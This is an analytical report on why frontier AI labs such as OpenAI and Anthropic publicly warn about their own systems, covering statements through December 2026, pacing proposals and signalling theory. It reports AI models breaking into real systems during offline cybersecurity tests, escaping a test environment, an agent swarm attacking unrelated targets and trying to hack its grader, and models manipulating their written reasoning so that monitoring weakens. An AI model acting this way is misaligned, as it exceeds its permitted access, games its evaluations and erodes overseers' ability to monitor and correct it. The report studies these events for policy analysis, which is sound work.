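# Why frontier AI companies publicly acknowledge risks from their own systems, and what those statements change in policy and company conduct

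## What counts as a company acknowledging risk

A risk acknowledgement is a public statement by a frontier lab, one of its leaders or a member of its staff that the lab's own systems, or systems of the type it builds, could seriously harm society. A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the highest capability of the day. Remarks about a competitor's product and admissions that a chatbot gets facts wrong do not count. Founders, executives and researchers at these labs have made risk acknowledgements for about a decade while continuing to build the models.

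California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025) sets numerical thresholds for how grave a risk must be. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than a billion dollars of damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Many of the labs' own statements concern a far more severe outcome, human extinction.

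The two leading AI labs in December 2026 are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT-6 models, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that Anthropic listed its shares in November at a valuation of about $1.3 trillion. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter comparing the two companies, called the frontier "a two-horse race", though most lists would add Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Meta, Elon Musk's SpaceX and Chinese developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek train models somewhat behind these. Because the frontier moves, lawmakers define it by a measurable quantity, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) gives the threshold as 10^25 operations in the European Union and 10^26 in California and New York.

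Companies in other industries seldom volunteer that their next product might endanger people who never bought it. Drug makers list side effects because regulators require it, and those warnings concern the people who take the drug. Tobacco and oil companies spent decades disputing evidence of wider harm. Observers disagree sharply about why AI companies acknowledge such risks because doing so is so unusual.

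### The terms the labs use

A lab first trains a model on a vast amount of text and then improves it by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score is only a proxy for what the developers wanted, so a model can learn to raise it without doing the task.

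Misalignment means that a model acts against the intentions of its developers or users. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a paper on how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, defines it slightly more broadly to also include conflict with ethical standards. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, considers generalization the central difficulty in *An Alien Mind* (2026). A lab can reward good conduct in situations that arise in training, but it cannot be sure that the model will behave as well in unfamiliar ones.

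Recursive self-improvement is the point at which AI systems design and train their own successors with little human involvement. The worry is that each generation of models would then arrive before people could check the last. Nobody has announced reaching this point. OpenAI said in September 2026 that people still set its research priorities, and that more than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention (Fortune, 2026). Hashim and colleagues wrote that, by November, new evidence from both leading labs had persuaded many people that recursive self-improvement was very close.

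Labs set out their precautions in a safety framework, a written policy on which dangerous abilities they test for and what they must do when a model has them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers specify in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. These are called capability thresholds. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025 and that most risk management in the field remains voluntary. When a lab releases a model, it usually also publishes a system card, which reports the tests it ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it applied.

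### Five kinds of acknowledgement

Acknowledgements of risk can be general warnings by leaders, findings about a named model, incident disclosures, risk factors in securities filings, or statements by staff. They differ in who speaks, which danger the speaker names, who is supposed to act, and what the speaker promises, though people often quote them together as if they were the same kind of statement.

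Pachocki's essay, which OpenAI published on September 6, 2026, is a general warning from a company leader. So is the essay of nearly 20,000 words in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that humanity "needs to wake up", as reported in The Irish Times' *‘Humanity needs to wake up’ to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief* (2026). Pachocki writes mostly as "I", but the essay is on OpenAI's site and at points he speaks for the company. He warns that machine intelligence may rise too rapidly for anyone to align and monitor it, and says that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He wants outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce mandatory safety bars for continued development, and he asks governments to make international coordination a top priority. OpenAI's own part is to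 "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but he does not say what would show that this is needed. He also says that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier.

A month earlier, OpenAI had made a much narrower statement. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, is a statement by the company as a whole about the danger of computer attacks from one unreleased model, Astra. A model crosses OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for this danger if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI said that after several days of testing it could not rule out that Astra had crossed this threshold, which under its own policy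 was enough to act on. OpenAI took most of the action itself. It used isolated test environments, restricted network access, monitored every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet the stricter controls. Government agencies and outside safety organisations helped with testing. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) describes a similar finding by Anthropic, which reported in February 2026 that two named Claude models were more open to misuse in some computer-use settings, including small steps towards chemical weapons.

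In its share prospectus of October 26, Anthropic describes a larger danger than OpenAI did in its August post and promises far less. US rules require any company that sells shares to the public to list what could hurt the investment. Ortutay (2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*) counted 93 pages of these risk factors out of 335. Mills (2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*) put them at 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's filing, and found no precedent in modern history for warnings this extreme. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also told them that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident, as Nolan (2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*) noted. Chakravorti (2026, *Anthropic’s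 IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*) objected that the company had said little about the risks to everyone else. The objection is fair, but it applies mostly to the form, which is meant for people deciding whether to buy shares and presents a harm to humanity as something that "could adversely affect our business". The form also limits what anyone can infer from the wording. Shareholders can sue over omitted risks and false statements, so the company's lawyers have reason both to include everything and to avoid exaggeration.

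An incident disclosure describes something that has already happened. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests that should have had no internet connection. A disclosure like this gives dates and the number of test runs reviewed (141,006), and affected parties can contradict it. The company still decides how to interpret the events, and its interpretation can change. In July, Anthropic judged them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said they reflected both an operational failure and two alignment problems.

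Staff who speak about risk have the least authority over what a lab does. In September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, saying of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He also said that the risk from current models was low, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, and a colleague, Samuel Marks, said he was speaking in a personal capacity. None of them could commit Anthropic to anything. Hubinger runs a team, which blurs the line between staff and leaders, but what matters here is whether the person speaks for the company.

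### Telling cause from coincidence

For every statement of these kinds, we can ask why the speaker made it and what it changed. The motive is hard to determine because a speaker could say the same thing out of real fear, to sell a product or to shape regulation. The effects are probably even harder to establish, although laws and release dates are on the record, because the statements tend to come in the same weeks as incidents, legal duties and commercial plans, any of which could have caused the change on its own.

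Events in June 2026 show how hard it is to tell whether a company's statement about risk changed its conduct. On June 1, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus. Days later it suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown in AI development, provided that its peers around the world agreed and someone could enforce the terms. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) discussed the two events together and recalled an old accusation that the company engaged in "doom marketing". On June 12, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. By June 16, Roytburg (2026) had described the government's power to shut the company down as a problem for the share sale in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*. If Anthropic behaved more cautiously that summer, the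 slowdown post, the planned share sale and the government's action are all possible explanations.

It was also unclear in August whether the leading labs were slowing down because of risk. On August 19, Siegler suggested in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) that they had "sort of paused" without any formal agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic had both just disclosed break-ins by their models, and OpenAI had issued its warning about Astra. But the White House was also planning to vet frontier models before release, and Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, had proposed an industry body to set testing standards. An ordinary gap between product launches would have looked much the same from outside.

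The law also complicates matters by requiring some disclosures that used to be voluntary. SB 53 obliges developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk whenever they deploy a new frontier model. A system card can carry that summary, so observers can infer less about a company's motives from the existence of a card than they could in 2024. Anthropic has one document for legal compliance and a separate one, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which it calls voluntary. Observers can infer much about a company's own intentions only from promises that go beyond the legal minimum.

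Checking dates helps show which measures were responses to a disclosed incident. Anthropic published an account of its improvements on August 31, a month after it disclosed the break-ins, but much of the work it described began before the disclosure. By its own account, the company had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in an effort that began in early April, and most teams had met their targets by early summer. Anthropic said it did this because its newest model had become a target for well-resourced attackers, which is both a safety reason and a commercial one.

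Occasionally, a statement's effect on another company's conduct can be traced. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had escaped a test environment. Anthropic began reviewing its own tests on July 23, citing OpenAI's disclosure, and found its three incidents the next day. The escape could not have prompted that review if OpenAI had kept quiet about it.

### A test for follow-through

Follow-through is a change in release, training, security or spending that an acknowledgement implies and that outsiders can check. A change passes the test if the company announced it or clearly implied it, if it has a date, if someone outside the company can verify it, and if it cost the company something it would rather have kept, such as time, sales or secrecy. The date matters because a change that came before the statement cannot be its result. Cost matters because talk that costs nothing is open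 to the insincere too. Four of the promises and changes from the summer of 2026 fare very differently:

| Promise or change | Announced or implied | Dated | Checkable from outside | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pachocki: OpenAI will withhold further scaling "as needed" | Announced | No date or trigger | No | Very high, if it happened |
| OpenAI: pause on Astra work that fell short of new controls | Announced | Start date only | Only through OpenAI's own account | Some research time, amount unknown |
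| Anthropic: pause on higher-risk training environments | Implied by the July disclosure | "Several weeks" | Only through Anthropic's own account | Training time |
| Anthropic: investigation by METR, an independent evaluator | Announced | Eight weeks at first | Yes, METR can confirm it | Little money, but staff may share confidential information |

Passing the test shows that a change followed the statement. Showing that the statement caused the change also requires checking whether a law already required it, whether the company had already planned it, and whether rivals that gave no warning did the same.

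In these four cases, the change that outsiders can best verify is among the least burdensome for the company, and they cannot verify the most burdensome promise at all. The evidence for the two pauses is the company's word. California's SB 53 gives that word some legal weight by forbidding a frontier developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. The ban exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, so it applies more easily to a false report of a pause than to a sincere forecast that turns out wrong.

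## The public statements from 2015 to December 2026

### From a blog post to the extinction statement

In February 2015, Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, gave his starkest warning about AI. He wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Soon afterwards he asked the United States and all other governments to regulate its development by requiring safeguards of developers and funding the groups that complied. He co-founded OpenAI that December, and his warning then applied to his own company's work.

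OpenAI's Charter of April 2018 added a promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The Charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI made the promise because it feared that the final stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, so much depended on its own opinion of a rival's values.

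The most quoted statement is a 22-word sentence that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published on May 30, 2023. Its signatories agreed that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of the three leading labs at the time signed it: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. So did Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and two senior Microsoft executives, Kevin Scott and Eric Horvitz. Meta's leaders did not. The signatories named a danger and ranked its importance, but they promised nothing and made no request to anyone in particular. That made the statement easy to sign for people who agreed on little else, and it leaves unclear what any of them thought should be done.

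Altman was more specific in his Senate testimony that month and in a post he wrote with Sutskever and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They proposed an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and suggested that developers could agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year. The labs now call deliberate control of the speed of frontier development "pacing", and the idea is at least three years older than the 2026 essays that made it prominent. None of the three chief executives had signed the March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, asked every lab for a six-month pause.

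### The gentler tone of 2024 and 2025

Over the next two years the same people wrote more about benefits. In October 2024 Amodei published Machines of Loving Grace, an essay on how powerful AI could cure diseases and speed up economic growth. In June 2025 Altman wrote in The Gentle Singularity, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," and added that it had so far been much less weird than it seemed it should be. He wanted the field to solve alignment and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, but he did not offer to slow down. He also described the help that AI tools already gave researchers as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and saw it as a reason to expect fast progress. A year later, both companies presented the same process as the chief danger in their warnings.

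The change of tone was uneven. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. In December 2025 OpenAI published a post about recursive self-improvement. According to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), the post called such self-improvement potentially dangerous if researchers do not share information about it.

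Amodei later attributed the quiet period to politics. He said that sensational voices had dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024, that a backlash followed, and that by 2025 enthusiasm for AI's opportunities was driving many political decisions. That may describe Washington accurately. His explanation also implies that how much a lab warns about risks depends partly on who is willing to listen, so a quiet year is weak evidence that its leaders had stopped worrying.

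### January to July 2026

Amodei's January 26 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, asked readers to imagine "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" appearing in about 2027, with some 50 million AI workers, each more capable than any Nobel laureate and able to take ten actions for every human one. He listed what a national security adviser should fear from such a country. It might have hostile goals, terrorists might use it to cause destruction, or a dictator or a company might use it to seize power. Even a peaceful one might cause mass unemployment or destabilize the world by changing it too quickly. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) put job losses at the top of its list of his warnings, although they fall under the fourth of his five categories.

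Amodei's essay is more guarded than its press coverage suggested. He rejected the view that misalignment is inevitable, "or even probable, from first principles", but called it a real risk that is hard to address. He thought humanity's odds were good. He asked companies for voluntary measures and governments for limited rules, because he thought heavier regulation could destroy economic value and might be based on a mistake. He wrote that far stronger action might become necessary, but only with "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for these remedies than for its warnings.

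Anthropic's next major statement was *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and company co-founder Jack Clark, which appeared on June 4. It warned about one mechanism, AI developing AI, and supported the warning with figures from inside the company. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. A typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the paper cautioned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In a standing test in which a model must speed up a small training program, the average speedup rose from about 3 times to about 52 times in under a year. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times. People still chose the goals and judged which results to trust.

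Favaro and Clark feared that if models came to build their successors unaided, today's rare misalignments could compound from one generation to the next until people lost control. They asked policymakers, researchers, civil society and other labs to work out how a slowdown could operate, and said Anthropic would research the verification it would need. Anthropic also made a conditional pledge, writing that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if two conditions were met. Developers would need systems that let them verify one another's restraint and prevent any of them from secretly jumping ahead, and the other developers at or near the frontier would also have to slow down verifiably. Even with both conditions met, the word "expect" makes this more a forecast of Anthropic's behaviour than a commitment.

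Several outlets misreported Anthropic's statement. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, said the company was urging an industry-wide pause. Anthropic had written that the world would benefit from having a slowdown or temporary pause available as an option, but it had not asked anyone to pause. The option did not yet exist, because nobody could verify that a rival had stopped. Scientific American quoted the sentence about the option in full and accurately reported that companies should be ready to slow down. The mistake is understandable, because Favaro and Clark also wrote that slowing the technology would probably be a good thing if it could be done effectively, which a hurried reader could take for a request. But their next sentence warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers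 used it to catch up. They also wrote that Anthropic could stop alone immediately, but that this would accomplish much less, since it would only change who was in front.

If readers mistake a company's conditional offer to pause for a call to pause, the company looks hypocritical when it trains its next model. But if it offered to pause once an inspection system exists, it breaks no promise by continuing until then, though it also risked little by making the offer.

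Altman and Pachocki published OpenAI's reply on June 8. On July 28, employees across the industry published a joint letter on the subject, Pacing the Frontier. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that the resulting acceleration was hard to predict. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the letter did not call for a stop or a pause. The signatories also left open when anyone should use the tools.

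Published counts of the signatures differ because the list kept growing. A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), saved a plain-text copy on the first day, *Pacing the Frontier*, with 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. A day after publication, Mowshowitz counted 1,224 in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and Nolan (2026) used the rounded figure in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The programmer Simon Willison gave 1,324 by August 2. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* dated a total of more than 1,290 to July 28 itself, but that must be a later count.

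The press presented the letter as coming from employees, and most signatories were employees. But Amodei, Clark, Jared Kaplan (Anthropic's chief science officer) and Pachocki also signed, and Mowshowitz noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the text. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman told reporters on July 29 that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording and that he had discussed with White House officials the "need" to pace development. This suggests that by midsummer managers and many of their researchers were willing to sign the same carefully limited request, and it makes the letter poor evidence of a staff revolt.

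### The September calls

OpenAI's most detailed warning of the year was Pachocki's essay of September 6, in which he promised to withhold further scaling "as needed" and called for mandatory safety bars. He based the call for safety bars partly on a weakness in how OpenAI monitors its models, which it does largely by reading the reasoning they write out before they answer. The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026) quoted his admission that the reliability of this method is "progressively diminishing", in part because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the essay, Pachocki expects recursive self-improvement within a few years, based on internal results.

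On the same day, OpenAI published a measure of how much work its agents were doing, which was 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) compares the two announcements. They are factually consistent, since Pachocki was worried about heavy reliance on agents. But they conflict as messages from one company, because a customer could read the second as an advertisement.

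Altman then told a company-wide meeting that OpenAI was open to slowing down, possibly alongside other labs. According to The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026), which cites Bloomberg, the meeting took place days after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned.

Amodei made the fullest case over the weekend of September 12 and 13, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," and gave two reasons. The first was that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next AI. The second was what he called the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Hugging Face is a platform on which developers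 share AI models. Amodei thought that a similarly misaligned swarm with greater capabilities could, within six to twelve months, take over the whole internet and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

In January Amodei said that stronger measures should wait for evidence of concrete danger, and in September he presented this incident as such evidence. That makes his change of position more credible than an unexplained one, but other causes are possible, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time.

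His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing, employee-like access to check safety practices, report incidents and examine how models are trained. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law prevented this. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and said it would take it whatever its rivals did. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also gave figures on how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power.

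Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". A lab could pace itself and still release a new model every few months. He did not specify in the plan how much labs should slow down, so outsiders cannot tell whether a lab slowed down deliberately or was just delayed.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but argued that Anthropic was winning that race and that the industry should not police itself. This objection is stronger against the voluntary first step of Amodei's plan than against the rest, because Amodei also asked governments to require evaluators at every frontier company.

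Altman answered on X on Sunday, September 13. According to the Chinese translation on the news site ifeng, he wrote that competitive pressure on the United States did not excuse recklessness or letting capabilities run ahead of alignment and monitoring. He too said that pacing did not mean stopping. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported that he thought the shift towards safety would be worthwhile despite its downsides. He backed a federal framework and asked for Washington's help with international coordination. Kumar, in *'No Reason Any Of Us Should Come To Work If...'*, reported that Altman also supported independent audits and shared safety standards.

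The next day, shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's main backers, fell 13% in Tokyo, and Samsung and SK Hynix each fell more than 4% in Seoul. Some investors evidently thought a slowdown was possible, but SoftBank's shares may also have fallen because Altman had confirmed that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026. A delayed listing is bad news for a large shareholder even if research does not slow down.

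### November and December: limits and numbers

The two chief executives published again on November 30, a few hours apart. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned the September plan into an outline for legislation. Lawmakers would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. They would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace the frontier as a whole. He rejected a pause in AI development more bluntly than before, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", which should settle any remaining doubt about the June reports.

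He also announced new commitments. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic was delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. The company would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones. Both commitments include a number, which is rare among these statements.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, because even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should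 be willing to say the same (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They also wrote that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI.

By the end of November the two companies had made at least five promises to stop, slow or step aside in some circumstance:

| Promise | What would trigger it | Who decides that it has happened |
|---|---|---|
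| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | A safety-minded rival comes close to AGI | OpenAI, through case-by-case agreements |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Verification exists and other frontier developers verifiably slow down | Not settled; Anthropic wrote that a credible pause needs an adjudicator |
| Pachocki, September 2026 | Withholding further scaling is "needed" | OpenAI |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Anthropic no longer believes that it can build AI safely | Anthropic |
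| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Superintelligence would mean surrendering human control | OpenAI |

For four of the five promises, the company that made the promise also judges whether the time has come to fulfill it. Anthropic's June pledge is the exception, and it depends on mechanisms that nobody had built.

Pachocki had meanwhile proposed something that outsiders might one day be able to check. In November he published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability *p* to the word or word-fragment that comes next. The loss is the average of −log *p* over the passage. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a model that always gave the right continuation a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. A lower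 loss or perplexity means better prediction and usually a more capable model.

Pachocki suggested that developers agree on "common limits", defined by perplexity together with other metrics. Each developer would promise to stay below a limit until it had met a specific goal for how well it can understand and monitor its models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed his data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on code that OpenAI had kept out of training. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

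This evidence, which comes from a competitor's records, gives some support to Amodei's September claim that progress had sped up sharply. However, the trend steepens some months before the summer he named, and a loss curve cannot show whether AI's contribution to research caused the change. The steeper trend is also based on few points, since the data cover only 13 models over four years.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) judged a limit on perplexity worth having but weaker than other pacing proposals, partly because labs could game it. For example, a developer could probably build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its perplexity would be high enough to comply with the limit.

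Kaplan (2026) replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's own curve. He warned of recursive self-improvement without human oversight, which he said "we must avoid" given how uncertain alignment remains. He addressed other labs more than governments, and offered to work with those labs on shared measures. He considered loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, partly because it captures only pretraining, and later reinforcement learning teaches a model much of what makes it useful or dangerous.

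As Kaplan noted, labs rarely share this kind of data, so both companies gave up some secrecy by sharing it. Most of the earlier warnings did not require that, but neither company has yet accepted a limit. Outsiders cannot reproduce OpenAI's figures because the test text comes from its private code.

### What the other developers admit

Google DeepMind's leaders accept the most severe risks in principle but have campaigned less on them than Amodei or Altman. Hassabis signed the extinction statement, and in April 2025 the lab's researchers published a long paper on AGI safety that listed the permanent destruction of humanity among the harms to prevent. In August 2026 Hassabis proposed an industry body to set testing standards, which was more a request for better testing than for slower development. Google employees also signed the July letter.

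Microsoft develops AI and is one of OpenAI's largest backers. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said in December 2025 that the company would not keep developing a system with the potential to run away from people. Altman and Brockman made the same type of promise, and in both cases it is unclear who would judge whether the condition had been met.

Meta's leaders have been the most dismissive. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist until late 2025, called the idea that AI threatens human existence "complete B.S." in a 2024 interview. In his July 2025 essay on personal superintelligence, Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged that the technology will raise "novel safety concerns" but said little about what they are. Yet Meta employees signed Pacing the Frontier, so a company's official silence doesn't reliably show what its researchers believe.

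Elon Musk has said the most about AI risk but made the fewest commitments. He signed the pause letter in March 2023, the same month he incorporated his own lab, xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. A year later he put the chance that AI ends humanity at 10% to 20%. In September 2026 he posted on X that he agreed with Amodei about slowing down, but he would face no added penalty if the statement were insincere.

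The labs also disagree about which danger deserves a response. In July, days before Pacing the Frontier, other companies signed a letter praising open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, but Anthropic did not sign. Three days later, as Willison recounted, Anthropic warned that authoritarian governments could build more powerful models than America's and that models could help with cyberattacks or biological attacks. It asked for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers, and said it had never advocated a ban on open weights. Companies have an obvious reason to see less danger in open weights if they give their models away, and more if they sell access to closed ones.

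Chinese developers have made fewer such statements, which tend to focus more on AI's effects on society than on extinction. Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, said at a conference in November 2025 that AI could take over most human work within 10 to 20 years and that technology companies should act as guardians. Zhipu, a Beijing lab, was one of sixteen companies that made safety commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and DeepSeek was one of seventeen Chinese firms that signed a domestic set that December. Both sets are mostly about testing and transparency. Because the Chinese government supervises public speech, outsiders can infer little about these firms' private views from their reticence. That reticence is still relevant to Anthropic's June pledge, which requires well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions.

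## What theory predicts about a company that warns against its own product

Since the 1970s, economists have studied how far a listener should believe a speaker who knows more and gains from being believed. Their models show which statements and actions could separate a worried company from one that only sounds worried, though they cannot reveal what Sam Altman or Dario Amodei thinks.

Most of the reasons that supporters and critics of the labs give for a company warning against its own product fall into seven groups. The company's leaders may believe the warning. They may be advertising how capable the product is, seeking rules that burden rivals, heading off stricter rules, protecting the company from lawsuits, or trying to recruit and keep staff. Or they may want to stop racing their rivals, which no company can do unless the others stop too. Several of these can be true at once.

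### When cheap talk is informative

Cheap talk is a statement that is as easy to make insincerely as sincerely. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that such talk can be informative, contrary to the common view that it is always worthless. They imagine an employer deciding whether to give an applicant, Sally, a demanding or an undemanding job. If Sally would be unhappy in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie about her ability, so the employer can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and nobody can easily monitor her work, she will claim high ability whatever the truth, and the employer learns nothing from the claim.

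*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when a speaker's interests differ somewhat from the listener's, the speaker can credibly report only a range in which the truth lies. The ranges become more informative as their interests converge.

Suppose the danger from a lab's models is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the lab knows the figure. The government sets precautions equal to the danger it expects, while the lab wants them 0.1 higher than the true danger, perhaps because strict rules hurt its rivals more. The government can't trust an exact figure, because the lab would inflate it. But the lab can credibly say "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" otherwise. The government responds with the middle of each range, 0.15 or 0.65. A lab whose danger is exactly 0.3 wants precautions of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses,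 so no lab gains by switching messages. With a gap of 0.1 between what the lab wants and the true danger, the government can't get a more detailed report than this, and once the gap reaches 0.25, it learns nothing from the lab's statements.

In this example the lab says "high" over 70% of the range, so its warnings convey less about the danger than its reassurances do. The opposite is true of a lab that wants weaker precautions than the danger deserves. People usually assume that a company selling a product leans towards reassurance, which would make its warnings unusually credible. Those who explain the warnings as advertising or as an attack on rivals are in effect arguing that AI companies lean towards alarm.

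Investors, customers, regulators and employees all hear the same statement, and a lab may want to bias it differently for each. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) argues that explicit ethical commitments signal ethical intent only if companies that make them reliably behave better than companies that don't. That rule is sound for a regulator but too strict for a listener whose interests match the speaker's, as Sally's first case shows.

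### Why a cost can make a signal credible

A costly signal is an action that an insincere speaker would lose too much by copying. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, traces the idea to the economist Michael Spence, who used education as his example. Employers can't see ability directly, but able workers find it easier to get a degree. If the degree is hard enough for less able workers, only able workers will get one, and employers can infer ability from it even if the course taught nothing useful.

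A costly signal works only if it costs a sincere speaker less than an insincere one. Suppose public trust is worth 10 to any lab, and a pause in development costs 12 in lost sales. An insincere lab won't pause. A sincere lab that values the reduced danger at 5 has a net cost of 7, so it will. If trust becomes worth 15, both labs pause and observers can no longer tell them apart. A pause of fixed length therefore becomes weaker evidence of sincerity as public trust becomes more valuable.

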